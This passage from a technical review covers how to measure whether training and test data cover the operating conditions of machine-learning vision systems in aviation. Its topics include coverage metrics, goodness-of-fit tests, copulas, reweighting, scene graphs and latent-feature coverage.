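An image that adds nothing but a new full cell would score 0.2, so the person labelling would see the helicopter over water first.

Katragadda and colleagues tested the method on six tabular datasets, again without images. When the same type of classifier selected the examples and learned from them, picking examples by coverage alone did worse than random picking on four of the six datasets. Multiplying the coverage score by the classifier's uncertainty about each example worked much better. This combined method gave the best result in 6 of 18 trials, compared with 7 for an established method in which several classifiers vote.

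The combined method did best when the researchers reused the selected data to train a different type of classifier. In the eight cases where the new classifier was clearly better than the original, the method beat random selection every time, by between 0.1% and 6.3%. This could be useful in aviation, where a labelled dataset may stay in use through several versions of a detector. In the digit experiment, however, when the network was fine-tuned on strongly rotated digits, adding images with new pairs to a random sample made it less accurate, while sampling more broadly from the regions that contained such images helped.

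### Runway signs and centrelines

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, a project of the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, built a system that reads airport signs from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. Two different networks examine each image, and a monitor blocks the output if they disagree. The requirements for the data list six factors:

| Factor | Values |
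|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston, San Diego |
| Weather | Fair, rain, snow, fog |
| Time of day | Morning, afternoon, dusk, dawn |
| Distance to the sign | 3 intervals from 10 to 16 m |
| Camera height | 3 intervals from 1.0 to 1.9 m |
| Lateral offset | 3 intervals from 0 to 2 m |

The team tagged each image with the requirements it meets, and its software charts how well the data cover each requirement. There are 20 requirements, one for each value, and four images could satisfy all of them. Those four images would contain at most 60 of the 166 pairs and fill 4 of the 1,296 cells. The requirements would also allow every snowy image to come from Boston at dusk.

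The tags already contain everything needed to count pairs, so this stronger check would take almost no extra work. The developers would have to decide whether to include snow in San Diego in the total number of pairs. It almost never snows there, but the flight simulators that generate the images can produce it.

Set difference coverage would suit this design well. The two networks were trained on separate datasets from different simulators so that they would be less likely to share an error. But if both datasets lack fog at dawn, both networks may misread the same sign in the same way, and the monitor would then detect no disagreement. Comparing the pairs in each dataset with the full list of 166 would reveal such shared gaps.

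NASA's SYSAI, a tool for statistical analysis of systems with learned components, searches for combinations of conditions that cause failures. Researchers at Ames applied it to a network that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline. The tool fits a statistical model to simulation results and uses it to choose further simulations near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. It therefore concentrates on combinations whose outcome is uncertain, including those of three or more conditions, whereas a covering array spreads its tests equally across all pairs regardless of how the system performs on them. The search requires a simulator that reproduces the conditions faithfully.

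## Matching the data to operational statistics

Coverage ratios and pair counts measure only whether a condition is present. A dataset for the toy envelope could have one image in each of 287 cells and a million in the last. It would have 100% coverage by every measure described so far, although nearly all of its images would come from one cell. A developer can detect that such a dataset is unrepresentative only by comparing it with records of how often each condition occurs in flight.

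### Where the expected proportions come from

Recorded positions come mostly from ADS-B, a system through which aircraft broadcast where they are. Airports issue regular weather reports and publish the dimensions of their runways. A developer can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and place. Encounter models, which researchers fit to radar tracks, generate realistic pairs of flight paths for aircraft that come close to each other.

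No record lists the background behind another aircraft, but a developer can estimate it by extending the line of sight past that aircraft. If the line never meets the ground, the background is sky or cloud. Otherwise, a land-cover map shows whether it is terrain or water.

These records are biased too. The traffic detector is meant to find aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but ADS-B data omit them. The developer also has to remove flights outside the ODD, such as night flights, from the records before calculating proportions.

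The developer must also decide whether to match proportions of frames or proportions of encounters. Suppose a camera records every aircraft within 4 km. An aircraft closing head-on at 240 knots is in range for about 32 seconds, while one that the ownship overtakes at 20 knots is in range for about six and a half minutes, so the overtaking encounter produces 12 times as many frames. The generalization bound concerns images, so it is calculated from proportions of frames, whereas collision risk depends on proportions of encounters.

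### Tests for a single parameter

Cima and colleagues recommend classical goodness-of-fit tests for explicit operating parameters, which have few dimensions. For categories such as background, the usual choice is the chi-square test:

X² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Here Oᵢ is the observed number of cases in category i and Eᵢ is the expected number. Suppose that 80% of operational encounters are against sky and 20% against terrain, and that a dataset of 1,000 independent encounters has 770 against sky and 230 against terrain. Then X² = 30²/800 + 30²/200 = 5.6. With two categories, X² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time if the encounters were sampled in the operational proportions, so this dataset fails the test at the 5% level.

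The test is poor at detecting that a rare category is missing. With the earlier proportions of 90% sky, 9.9% terrain and 0.1% water, 1,000 encounters should include one against water. If the dataset has none, water adds only (0 − 1)²/1 = 1 to X², which is below the limit of 5.99 for three categories. The developer would need about 6,000 independent encounters before the absence of water alone caused a rejection.

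The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits continuous parameters such as altitude and needs no intervals. It uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is the largest gap between Fₙ(x), the share of the data at or below x, and F(x), the share expected in operation. For n independent cases, the data fail the test at the 5% significance level if D exceeds about 1.36/√n. If 40% of flights are expected to take place below 1,000 ft but only 5% of the data come from that range, D is at least 0.35. The limit for 100 flights is 0.136, so even a dataset that small would fail.

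This test is good at detecting a shift of the whole distribution but nearly insensitive to differences at its extremes. If 0.5% of cases in operation have a bank angle above 45 degrees and the data have none, the gap is only 0.005, and detecting it takes about 74,000 independent cases. Both tests can therefore pass a dataset that lacks the edge cases, so neither can replace a count of filled cells.

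If the expected distribution comes from a sample of flight records, the developer needs the limits for the two-sample version of the test, because the records contain random error too. Directions such as sun azimuth have no natural starting point, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov result depends on which direction is chosen as zero. Kuiper's test, which has its own limits, avoids this by adding the largest gap above the expected cumulative distribution to the largest gap below it.

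### Why large image sets fail these tests

Both tests reject almost every dataset when they are applied to individual frames. For example, a dataset might have 370 recordings of 540 frames each (199,800 frames), with one background per recording. If 80% of operational encounters are against sky, a correct sample should have about 296 sky recordings, give or take 8. A chi-square test that treats every frame as independent allows the share of sky to deviate by only 0.18 percentage points. A single recording changes the share by 0.27 points, so the dataset passes only if it has exactly 296 sky recordings. The chance of that is about 5%, so the test rejects about 95% of correct samples instead of the intended 5%.

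Counting recordings instead of frames removes this error if the recordings are independent, but flights by one crew on one afternoon may not be. *Statistical modeling of dependence structures* deals with the same problem in airline flight data. It tests whether measurements are independent and identically distributed, uses statistical models to transform those that aren't, and then analyses how the measurements depend on each other.

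Even when the images are independent, a rejection can reflect a difference too small to matter. If 80.5% of 200,000 such images show sky instead of the expected 80%, X² is 31, and the probability of a value at least that large is about 2 in 100 million. But if a detector misses 1% of aircraft against sky and 10% against terrain, this difference changes its overall miss rate only from 2.80% to 2.76%.

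A better approach is to set a tolerance first and then require evidence that the difference is within it. In this example, an error of 2 points in the share of sky changes the miss rate by 0.18 points, which might be acceptable. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is within 2 points of 80% takes at least 1,540 independent recordings. A small dataset easily passes an ordinary goodness-of-fit test but fails under this rule for lack of evidence.

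### Distances between joint distributions

The tank photographs matched the expected share of each time of day and the expected share of tanks, but not the combinations. The same can happen with two ordinary operating parameters:

| Condition | Operation | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Sky, clear | 60% | 55% |
| Sky, hazy | 20% | 25% |
| Terrain, clear | 15% | 20% |
| Terrain, hazy | 5% | 0% |

Both columns have 80% sky and 75% clear air, so the dataset passes every single-parameter test even though it has no hazy terrain. A chi-square test on all four combinations would detect this fault with about 95 independent encounters. With hundreds of combinations or more, most expected counts are too small for that test, so developers need a different measure.

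One option is a divergence, which summarises the difference between two distributions in a single number. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

If P is the operational distribution and Q the dataset's distribution, D(P‖Q) is infinite here because hazy terrain has a positive pᵢ and a qᵢ of zero. This makes D(P‖Q) a useful check for missing conditions, but on a fine grid it would be infinite for almost any real dataset. D(Q‖P) is only 0.065, and the missing condition contributes nothing to it. The Hellinger distance, √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)), is 0.17 here. It always lies between 0 and 1 and is the same in both directions.

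Divergences on a grid depend on the choice of intervals. A kernel distance, also known as maximum mean discrepancy, compares the data points directly:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The kernel k measures how similar two conditions are, from 1 for identical to near 0 for very different. The first term is the average similarity of two random draws from the operational records, and the second is the same average for the dataset. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between a record and an image. The result is zero if the two distributions are equal.

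The kernel has to compare combinations of parameter values. If k is 1 when background and visibility both match and 0 otherwise, MMD² for the table is 0.01. If k instead counts how many of the two parameters match, MMD² is zero and does not reveal the fault, because it then depends only on the separate proportions for each parameter. For continuous parameters, the kernel also has a width, which matters for the same reasons as the width of the bumps in kernel density estimation.

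To judge whether a kernel distance could be due to chance, a developer can pool the operational records and the dataset, split them at random many times and recalculate the distance each time. Each split must keep frames from the same flight together, or correlated frames will cause false rejections here too. A distance of 0.1 has no obvious meaning for safety. A developer can use the distance to rank two datasets or track progress, but an acceptance limit needs a separate argument about how much the difference would affect the error rate.

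### Approach statistics from Lisbon

In *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues from Mälardalen University and the aircraft manufacturer Saab built image datasets from operational statistics and tested whether the details of those statistics mattered. They used ADS-B positions from the OpenSky Network, a public archive, for Airbus A320s landing at Lisbon. They kept positions within 9 nautical miles of the runway and below 10,000 ft where the aircraft was descending at 500 ft per minute or more. They then removed tracks not inbound to the chosen runway and points with implausible heights.

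From the data for January 2021, they made four training sets of 8,000 images each:

- **Continuous normal.** They divided the approach into eight intervals of 1 nautical mile and calculated the mean and standard deviation of altitude and lateral position in each. Smooth curves through these values gave a normal distribution at every distance, from which they drew positions.
- **Discrete normal.** They drew from the same kind of distribution but used each interval's own mean and standard deviation, without smoothing.
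- **Perturbation.** They picked recorded positions and shifted each by a random amount within a box 40 m on a side.
- **Raw.** They used recorded positions unchanged.

The flight simulator X-Plane rendered a view from each position, always at 2 p.m., without clouds, and with the aircraft level and aligned with the runway. The researchers trained the same type of network on each set and tested all four networks on raw positions from February and from March and April.

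The two methods that use normal distributions don't reproduce the joint distribution of altitude and lateral position, because they draw the two separately and lose any link between them at a given distance. A normal distribution is also symmetric. Some aircraft turned onto the approach late from one side, and the discrete method generated mirror images of them where no aircraft had flown. The perturbed positions stay close to real ones, but a 20 m shift has more effect near the runway, changing the viewing angle by over 2 degrees at 500 m and by less than a tenth of a degree at 8 nautical miles.

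These differences had little effect on accuracy. The perturbation method did slightly better on runways that appeared large in the image, and the discrete normal method did slightly better on small, distant ones. In both cases, the better method had the widest spread of positions at that range. The raw positions matched the test conditions best but gave no advantage. Lindén and colleagues conclude that variety helps a network generalise, although such small gains could also be due to chance.

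They next tested two of the networks on images that varied one parameter at a time: time of day, roll, pitch, yaw, cloud or airport. Changing the airport had by far the largest effect. Accuracy fell sharply at Paris-Orly, and at Hamad International Airport in Qatar it was a small fraction of the accuracy at Lisbon. Of the other parameters, roll, pitch and yaw mainly affected accuracy on close views, while cloud and time of day mainly affected it on distant ones.

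A developer could therefore match the recorded positions almost perfectly and have a network that passes every test on them but fails at another airport. The networks were trained on only one airport, so a large drop is unsurprising, and the experiment doesn't show how many airports would be enough. But it shows that varying a parameter that is constant in the records can matter much more than matching the parameters with the best records. Lindén and colleagues suggest applying the position statistics from one airport to others with little ADS-B data. That would make it easier to include more airports, but it assumes that pilots fly similar approaches at all of them, which terrain or a steep glide slope can prevent.

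The link to real images is weaker. In a test using ten videos of landings at Stockholm Skavsta, training on synthetic images before real ones raised the average accuracy score from 78.5 to 79.5, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Because all the videos were from one airport, the test couldn't show whether the synthetic images help at an unfamiliar one.

### Dependence between parameters

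Sampling each parameter separately can badly underestimate how often extremes occur together. If two conditions each occur on 1% of flights and are independent, they occur together on 0.01% of flights. If instead the second occurs on 30% of the flights that have the first, they occur together on 0.3%, which is 30 times as often.

A copula describes this dependence separately from the individual distributions. By a theorem of Abe Sklar, any joint distribution F of d parameters can be written as

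F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

where F₁ to F_d are the cumulative distributions of the single parameters and C is the copula. Fitting C directly is difficult for many parameters. A vine copula builds it from d(d − 1)/2 copulas for two parameters each. Every pair can have its own form of dependence, including forms in which extreme values coincide more often than an ordinary correlation would imply.

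*Integration of Vine Copula Dependence Structures into Subset Simulation* (Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vine copula to estimate how often an airliner runs off the end of a runway. A physical model calculates the stop margin, the length of runway left when the aircraft stops, from 12 factors such as headwind, landing mass and the delay before braking. The researchers fitted the vine copula for these factors, which form 66 pairs, to an airline's recorded flight data.

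Because overruns are so rare, they used subset simulation, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones:

1. Simulate 10,000 landings and keep the 1,000 with the smallest stop margins. The largest of these margins is a threshold that about 10% of landings fall below.
2. Make small random changes to the kept landings to generate 10,000 new ones, all below the threshold.
3. Keep the worst 1,000 of these, which sets a lower threshold, and repeat until enough landings have a negative margin.
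4. Multiply the shares. Five thresholds passed with probability 0.1 each, and a last group in which 10% of landings overrun, give 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

That takes about 60,000 simulated landings. Ordinary random simulation would need 100 million to produce about 100 overruns.

On a dry runway with the second-highest flap setting, the estimated overrun probability was around one in a million, and higher with the copula than without. On a wet runway with full flaps, the simulation with the copula reached overruns after seven groups of landings instead of eight. The individual distributions were the same in both versions, so the increase came only from the dependence between the variables. Höhndorf and colleagues consider the higher figures more realistic, but nobody knows the true probability, so they couldn't confirm an improvement.

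*D-vine based correction of physics based model output* (2024) later compared the predicted and observed distributions of the risk measure for values between 2,500 and 3,000 m. The closest match, by Hellinger distance, came from the version that combined dependent inputs with a correction for the physical model's errors, so dependence may explain only part of the improvement.

A 2024 paper by Höhndorf, Dmitriev and colleagues applies vine copulas and subset simulation to the operating parameters of AI systems. Stefani and colleagues describe the method as concentrating testing on realistic combinations by discarding implausible ones. For a runway detector, a rendered image would replace the simulated landing, and the error in the runway's position could replace the stop margin. Stefani and colleagues object that the method doesn't reduce the number of parameters, while each pair of parameters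 adds quantities to estimate. The landing system's 16 parameters would form 120 pairs, and several of the parameters are categorical, which makes copulas harder to fit. There may also be very few records of the extreme combinations that matter most.

### Conditions derived from flight records

Christensen and colleagues derive the envelope itself from recorded data, using the bumps and threshold described earlier. Because their method merges repeated records, a condition seen 10,000 times has no more influence on the envelope's shape than one seen once. The method keeps the number of repeats only as documentation. The resulting envelope has limits but no operational distribution, so the developer still has to calculate the distribution from the original records.

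The method uses the frequency of conditions in the data to set its threshold. The developer sets aside some records that retain their original frequencies and chooses what share may fall outside the envelope, for example 10%. If future conditions come from the same distribution, the chance that one of them falls outside is at most 10%. This limit is an average over all conditions, so if only 0.1% of encounters happened over some unusual kind of ground, the envelope could exclude all of them and stay well within the limit.

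Christensen and colleagues tested the method on vertical and horizontal versions of a collision-avoidance system whose true envelopes they knew. With the 10% limit, the results were as follows:

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions used | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Accepted test conditions inside the true envelope | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Test conditions inside the true envelope that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

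The derived envelopes therefore include very little outside the true envelope but miss much of what is inside it, because the recorded flights didn't cover those conditions. They probably include less of the true envelope than the last row shows, since the researchers generated half of the test conditions by slightly changing recorded ones.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the records from one region of the vertical system's envelope. A convex hull around the remaining data wrongly accepted 55% of test points in that region, compared with 4.2% for the bumps. When they marked the region's records as outside the envelope, the figure fell to 0.55%.

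Christensen and colleagues stress that the method shows where data are dense rather than where flying is safe. The envelope would include dangerous conditions that pilots often encounter and exclude safe conditions that nobody recorded.

### Reweighting an uneven dataset

A developer who deliberately fills rare cells ends up with a dataset whose proportions differ from those in operation. For example, the detector that misses 1% of aircraft against sky and 10% against terrain has a miss rate of (1% + 10%)/2 = 5.5% on a test set split evenly between the two. If 80% of aircraft in operation appear against sky and the rest against terrain, the true rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

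The weighting described earlier, known as reweighting, corrects this. Each image receives a weight equal to its condition's share in operation divided by its share in the dataset. In the even test set, sky images have a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and terrain images 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the weighted average is 2.8%. The cost is that some images count for more than others, so random errors in those images matter more. The standard error of the weighted estimate is

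√( Σ W² · e(1 − e) / n )

where, for each condition, W is the share in operation, e the miss rate and n the number of independent test images. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 images.

| Sky / terrain images | Plain average | Reweighted | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 / 200 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.51 points |
| 500 / 500 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 0.45 points |
| 990 / 10 | 1.1% | 2.8% | 1.9 points |
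| 1,000 / 0 | 1.0% | Impossible | – |

The even split gives a slightly more precise estimate than the proportional one because most misses happen against terrain and the even split has more terrain images. If the miss rates were equal, its 1,000 images would give only as much precision as about 735 proportional ones. Reweighting can also make the estimate very sensitive to single images. In the third row, each terrain image has a weight of 20, so one extra miss against terrain raises the estimate by 2 points. In the last row, one condition has no images, and no weight can make up for that. Reweighting can therefore correct poor proportions only in a dataset that includes every condition.

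Reweighting the landing system's data could correct for the skew towards ordinary glide slopes, but not for the missing steep approaches from well off the centreline.

The weights also depend on an accurate operational distribution. If the true share of sky is 70%, the true miss rate is 3.7%, and an estimate based on 80% is wrong by 0.9 points, twice the standard error of the even split. Publishing the miss rate for each condition lets coastal and mountain operators apply their own proportions. This works only if the images within each condition are representative of it. For example, a thousand images of blue sky over Florida don't give the miss rate against sky in general.

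### Even or proportional data

Software engineers debated whether testing should reflect operational use long before neural networks. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) distinguishes operational testing, which concentrates on the faults that users will meet most often, from debug testing, which looks for as many faults as possible regardless of how often they would occur. Supporters of debug testing argue that software should be correct everywhere, that a precise operational distribution is often unavailable, and that testers of highly reliable systems need to find rare faults.

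The argument for operational testing is that it estimates the chance of failure in use, which is the quantity that matters, and focuses effort where failures would be most frequent. Stefani and colleagues cite this argument against their own method, which requires data in every remaining cell, however improbable. They call this kind of coverage likelihood-agnostic and admit that it can direct effort towards conditions that hardly ever occur.

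However, simply copying the operational distribution is also wasteful. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) points out that tests of a reliable system mostly produce no failures. With the detector above, a proportional sample of 1,000 labelled images would contain about 28 misses, and an even sample about 55. Methods such as those in *DeepSample* (2024) select test inputs with unequal probabilities and then correct for the selection, as reweighting does. This lets a tester find more failures and still estimate the operational failure rate.

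The strongest argument for covering conditions evenly is that rare conditions can dominate the risk. Suppose that one flight in 10,000 has a conflict that only the detector can resolve, and that in 0.1% of these conflicts the other aircraft appears against water. Suppose also that the system, after tracking, misses every aircraft against water but only one in 100,000 against other backgrounds. Misses against water then cause one collision per 10 million flights, and misses against all other backgrounds cause one per billion. The European Commission's goal for 2050, which Höhndorf and colleagues quote, is less than one accident per 10 million commercial flights, so misses against water alone would reach that limit.

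In the hazard assessment by Cima and colleagues, an unannounced loss of the pilot's traffic advisory is "major" if no other aircraft poses a threat and "hazardous" if one does. Most traffic that a camera records poses no threat, so images sampled in proportion to flight time would mostly show the less serious case.

An exact calculation weighted by operational frequency would correctly attribute 99% of the collisions in the example to water, but a proportional test set of realistic size would contain too few images of water to reveal the problem. It is therefore sensible to collect enough test images in every condition that could matter, then weight the results by operational frequency. The right mix for training data is less clear, because it changes what the network learns. The Lisbon experiment provides only weak evidence in favour of variety.

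There is still dispute over which cells a developer may leave empty. Even if the certification authority lets developers drop very rare combinations of conditions, they can seldom prove from flight records that a combination is rare enough. If a combination never appears in n independent flights, the 95% upper confidence limit on its frequency is about 3/n, so showing that it occurs on fewer than one flight in a million takes about three million flights without it. Estimating its frequency by multiplying the frequencies of the individual conditions takes far fewer records, but if the conditions tend to occur together, the estimate can easily be 30 times too low.

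## Measuring coverage of scene content and learned image features

Most of the parameters used so far describe the flight rather than the image, so very different scenes can fall in the same cell. In the toy envelope, an image of a helicopter alone in a smooth blue sky can share a cell with an image of a helicopter near a bird and just above the horizon.

In an example from Cima and colleagues, an aircraft detector mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. A full grid would not have revealed this risk either. It would have been more useful to know whether the training images contained cones and similar ground objects for the network to ignore, and how many of the helicopters lacked the R66's triangular rotor mount. To measure such content, a developer can either label what each image contains and count the labels, or let a network learn its own features and count those.

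### Listing scene elements

A list of scene elements can start from the requirements, pilots' experience and the detector's past mistakes. A traffic cone, for example, would be added because of a past mistake. For the toy traffic detector, a short list might be cloud edge, horizon, bird, ground vehicle, sun glint and second aircraft.

Recording only whether each element is present gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but omits where the element is relative to the target. Suppose 500 tiles contain the horizon, and in all of them the target is well above it. The horizon then counts as covered, although no tile shows an aircraft with the horizon behind it. Recording each element as absent, present but apart from the target, or touching or directly behind the target would reveal this gap. That gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, or 209,952 when multiplied by the toy envelope's 288 cells. Counting pairs keeps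 the number manageable, since the six elements have only 135 pairs of states.

### Tagging the images and the effect of wrong tags

People or software must then tag every image. People can recognise unusual objects, but they are slow and may disagree about where haze ends and cloud begins. A segmentation network assigns every pixel to a category such as sky, cloud or water. Because the training images already have a box around each aircraft, a program can use the pixel categories just outside the box to record what is behind the aircraft. However, the network can assign only the categories it was trained on.

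A vision-language model accepts an image and a written question, so a developer can add "Is there a bird near the aircraft?" without training another network. *SD4AS* (Toledo, 2025), a dissertation on the safety of automated cars, evaluates such models for extracting objects and their spatial relationships from camera images. A simulator already has data on the objects it draws, so they don't need to be extracted from images. *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that produces descriptions of objects and their relationships for CARLA, a driving simulator.

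Wrong tags usually make coverage look better than it is, because one false tag can fill an empty cell. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images contains no birds, and the tagger wrongly reports a bird in 0.5% of images. The dataset then appears to have 50 images with birds. If 10 images do contain birds and the tagger finds 8 of them, only 8 of about 58 bird tags are right. Missed tags are much less likely to make a filled cell look empty. If the tagger misses each of the 10 bird images independently with a probability of 20%, it will miss all of them about once in 10 million tries.

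The misses probably won't be independent, though, because a tagger is most likely to overlook small, faint objects, which are also hard for the detector. A person could remove most of the false tags by checking the images in each combination that has few of them, which takes a few minutes for 58 images. Finding the images with missed objects is harder because they are scattered among the other 9,942.

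### Scene graphs in road driving

Counting elements and their relationships together is most developed for cars. Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *S3C*, represent each camera image as a scene graph. The nodes of the graph are things such as cars, trucks and lanes, and its edges are relationships such as "to the left of" or "in". Toledo's dissertation describes the method in detail:

1. Generate a scene graph for each image.
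2. Remove details that don't matter, such as which of several identical cars is which.
3. Group the images whose simplified graphs have the same structure.
4. Divide the number of different graphs in the dataset by the number that are possible.

The denominator is hard to determine in general, so the method usually calculates it for one test requirement at a time. For example, a requirement might concern cars in the next lane to the left, at one or more of n distances. Each distance can be occupied or not, so there are 2ⁿ arrangements, or 2ⁿ − 1 without the one that has no cars.

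The researchers tested the method on 46,006 images from CARLA. They trained a network to steer on 80% of them and tested it on the rest, counting an error of more than 5 degrees as a failure. The network failed on 362 of the 9,197 test images. The table shows four of the five levels of detail they tried. "New failures" are those in scenes where the network had not already failed during training.

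| Graph contains | Different scenes | New failures in scenes absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 305 | 2.9% |
| Objects and relationships | 8,821 | 47% |
| Objects, relationships and lanes | 9,532 | 38% |
| Objects and detailed road structure | 22,987 | 63% |

A list of objects alone explains almost none of the failures, so the objects' positions matter too. But the figure in the last column also tends to rise as the scene definitions get finer. It would reach a meaningless 100% if every image counted as its own scene.

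A fairer comparison is with test images in general. At the third level of detail, 6,450 images each showed a scene that occurred nowhere else. If the researchers split the images at random, about a fifth of these went into the test set, and roughly 1,300 to 1,500 test images showed a scene absent from training. The network failed on 101 of them, or about 7%, compared with about 3.3% of the other test images. An unfamiliar scene is a useful signal because the failure rate was roughly twice as high in such scenes, but 261 of the 362 failures happened in scenes that the training data covered.

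The grouping also reveals redundant images. At the same level of detail, a quarter of all the images showed the same scene, an empty single-lane road. A traffic detector's tiles would probably be spread even less evenly across scenes, since most contain only sky or ground.

To find out what made the failures different, the researchers fitted a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the graphs. One branch isolated eight failures with a truck close by on the right, a car to the left in the same lane, another car ahead two lanes to the right, and little oncoming traffic. A developer could record scenes like this. However, separating a failure from the training images took 11 conditions on average, and a description that long may describe those particular images rather than the cause of the failures.

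These results also depend on perfect tags, because the simulator supplied the graphs. Toledo lists errors in the graphs as a limitation, since they carry through to every later step. At the third level of detail, the average graph had 16 nodes and 47 edges. If each node and edge independently had a 99% chance of being correct, about 53% of graphs that size would be entirely correct. Many of the others would appear to be new scenes, so a dataset of near-identical images could look varied.

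### Scene graphs in the air

The sky has no lanes, so these graphs would lose much of their structure. The distances would also have to change, because Toledo's driving rules use relationships for vehicles within 4 and 7 metres of each other, and the traffic detector's envelope starts at 10 metres.

A more basic difference is that the important relationships in the air are often optical. A hill 20 km behind a glider has no physical connection with it but determines whether the glider stands out. An aviation graph would therefore need relationships such as "in front of", "crosses the edge of" and "close to the sun in the image". Clouds and haze are awkward as nodes because they have no clear boundaries, so a program can't easily count the clouds. The graph should also describe one tile at a time, since the traffic detector's network can't use relationships between objects in different tiles.

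Graphs would still have the advantage of describing several aircraft at once, whereas each cell of the toy envelope describes only one. With four distance intervals, aircraft can occupy 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty sets of intervals, and a developer could check that the data include formations and crowded circuits as well as single aircraft.

Methods for analysing scenes over time may transfer more easily to aviation. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work that groups recorded driving by the vehicles' trajectories to find common situations and redundant recordings. Encounters between aircraft also have trajectories, and the tracker depends on them. Runway images are probably the best candidates for scene graphs, because runways, taxiways and markings have fixed positions relative to each other.

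### Cutting a learned feature space into cells

An autoencoder, the compressing network mentioned earlier as a possible distribution discriminator, provides features that nobody has to list. The coverage studies use a variational autoencoder, whose training pushes each compressed number, or latent dimension, towards a standard bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The calculation is then as follows:

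1. Train the autoencoder on a set of images.
2. Run each image through its first half, the encoder, which outputs a probable range for each latent dimension. Keep only the middle of each range, so that every image becomes a single point in the feature space.
3. Cut each dimension into sections of equal probability. For three sections, the cuts are at −0.43 and 0.43.
4. Count the combinations of sections that contain at least one image.

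If each dimension is divided into three sections, an image at (−1.2, 0.1, 0.9) falls in the cell "low, middle, high". The result is an ordinary coverage ratio, except that the parameters are learned rather than chosen by hand.

In *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) tried this on handwritten digits. (A manifold is the thin surface within the space of all possible images on which realistic ones are thought to lie.) They divided each of 8 dimensions into 3 sections, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and described the choice of 8 and 3 as arbitrary. They trained the autoencoder on MNIST digits and measured coverage on EMNIST, a larger collection with 28,000 images of each digit.

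They compared the result with neuron coverage, the share of neurons in the network under test that at least one test image activates. A related metric, neuron boundary coverage, counts how often the tests push neurons above or below the range of outputs seen in training. The last column gives Cramér's V, which measures how closely the covered items correspond to particular digits, from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one.

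| Metric | Images of one digit | All ten digits | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold coverage | 14% to 30% | 83.6% | 0.83 |
| Neuron coverage | 73.3% to 73.4% | 73.5% | 0.13 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.5% to 6.7% | 14.6% | 0.42 |

Neuron coverage does not work for this purpose, because a dataset containing only the digit zero gets almost the same score as one containing every digit. *TEASMA* (2023) notes that a few tests with common patterns can often satisfy neuron coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) observes that people who use the metric implicitly assume that raising it improves the tests. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) cites research that found little correlation between neuron coverage and test quality.

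Manifold coverage does much better, but its cells often mix different digits. The coverage figures for each of the ten digits alone add up to 215%, while all the digits together fill 83.6% of the cells, so an average filled cell contains 2.6 different digits. If a traffic detector's feature space were similar, a cell where both helicopter and drone images belong could count as covered after a test with only a helicopter image.

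The 60,000 MNIST training images filled 88.8% of the cells, leaving about 735 empty. If the eight dimensions followed independent normal distributions, each cell would hold about nine images on average, and perhaps one cell would be empty. Either no realistic digit belongs in the empty cells or the images don't follow the assumed distribution. In both cases, a developer can't treat the empty 11% of cells as missing data.

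### Input Distribution Coverage

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) tried to fix these problems in *Input Distribution Coverage*. They criticise the manifold study for keeping latent dimensions that carry no information, counting impossible combinations in the total, giving credit for unrealistic images, and requiring tests to cover every combination of values across all latent dimensions. The last requirement is impractical for larger feature spaces, since some of theirs have around 10⁸¹ cells.

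Their method first discards images that a separate filter flags as unfamiliar. It then drops latent dimensions that hardly respond to the image, and counts t-way combinations of sections of the remaining dimensions instead of full cells. To estimate which combinations are possible, it uses the fact that nearly all points in a normal distribution with many dimensions lie in a shell around the centre. With five dimensions, 99.99% of points should be between 0.25 and 5.22 from the centre. The method ignores images outside the shell and removes combinations that don't overlap it.

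In the worked example, the test set has four small pictures of simple shapes. The filter rejects one that is entirely black. The other three are encoded in five useful dimensions with four sections each, which gives 20 single values. The three pictures cover 11 of them, or 55%, and two additional suitable pictures would cover the other nine.

The best evidence for the method comes from the same collection, dSprites, because its makers varied shape, size, rotation and position systematically. In one test, images of two of the six sizes covered 61% of triples. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised coverage to 71%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63%. In 585 of 750 such comparisons, adding images with new content raised coverage more than adding roughly nine times as many images without it.

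Rotation was the exception. A square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, so the images didn't change when the recorded parameter did. Likewise, an aircraft's heading may make no difference to the picture over open water in flat light. Learned features can show that a developer is filling separate cells with images that look the same to the camera.

Dola and colleagues also report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of test images that a network gets wrong. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because they built each test set by adding images to the previous one, so neither coverage nor the number of errors could fall. The number of images in the set would have correlated with the errors just as well. A convincing test would compare sets of equal size.

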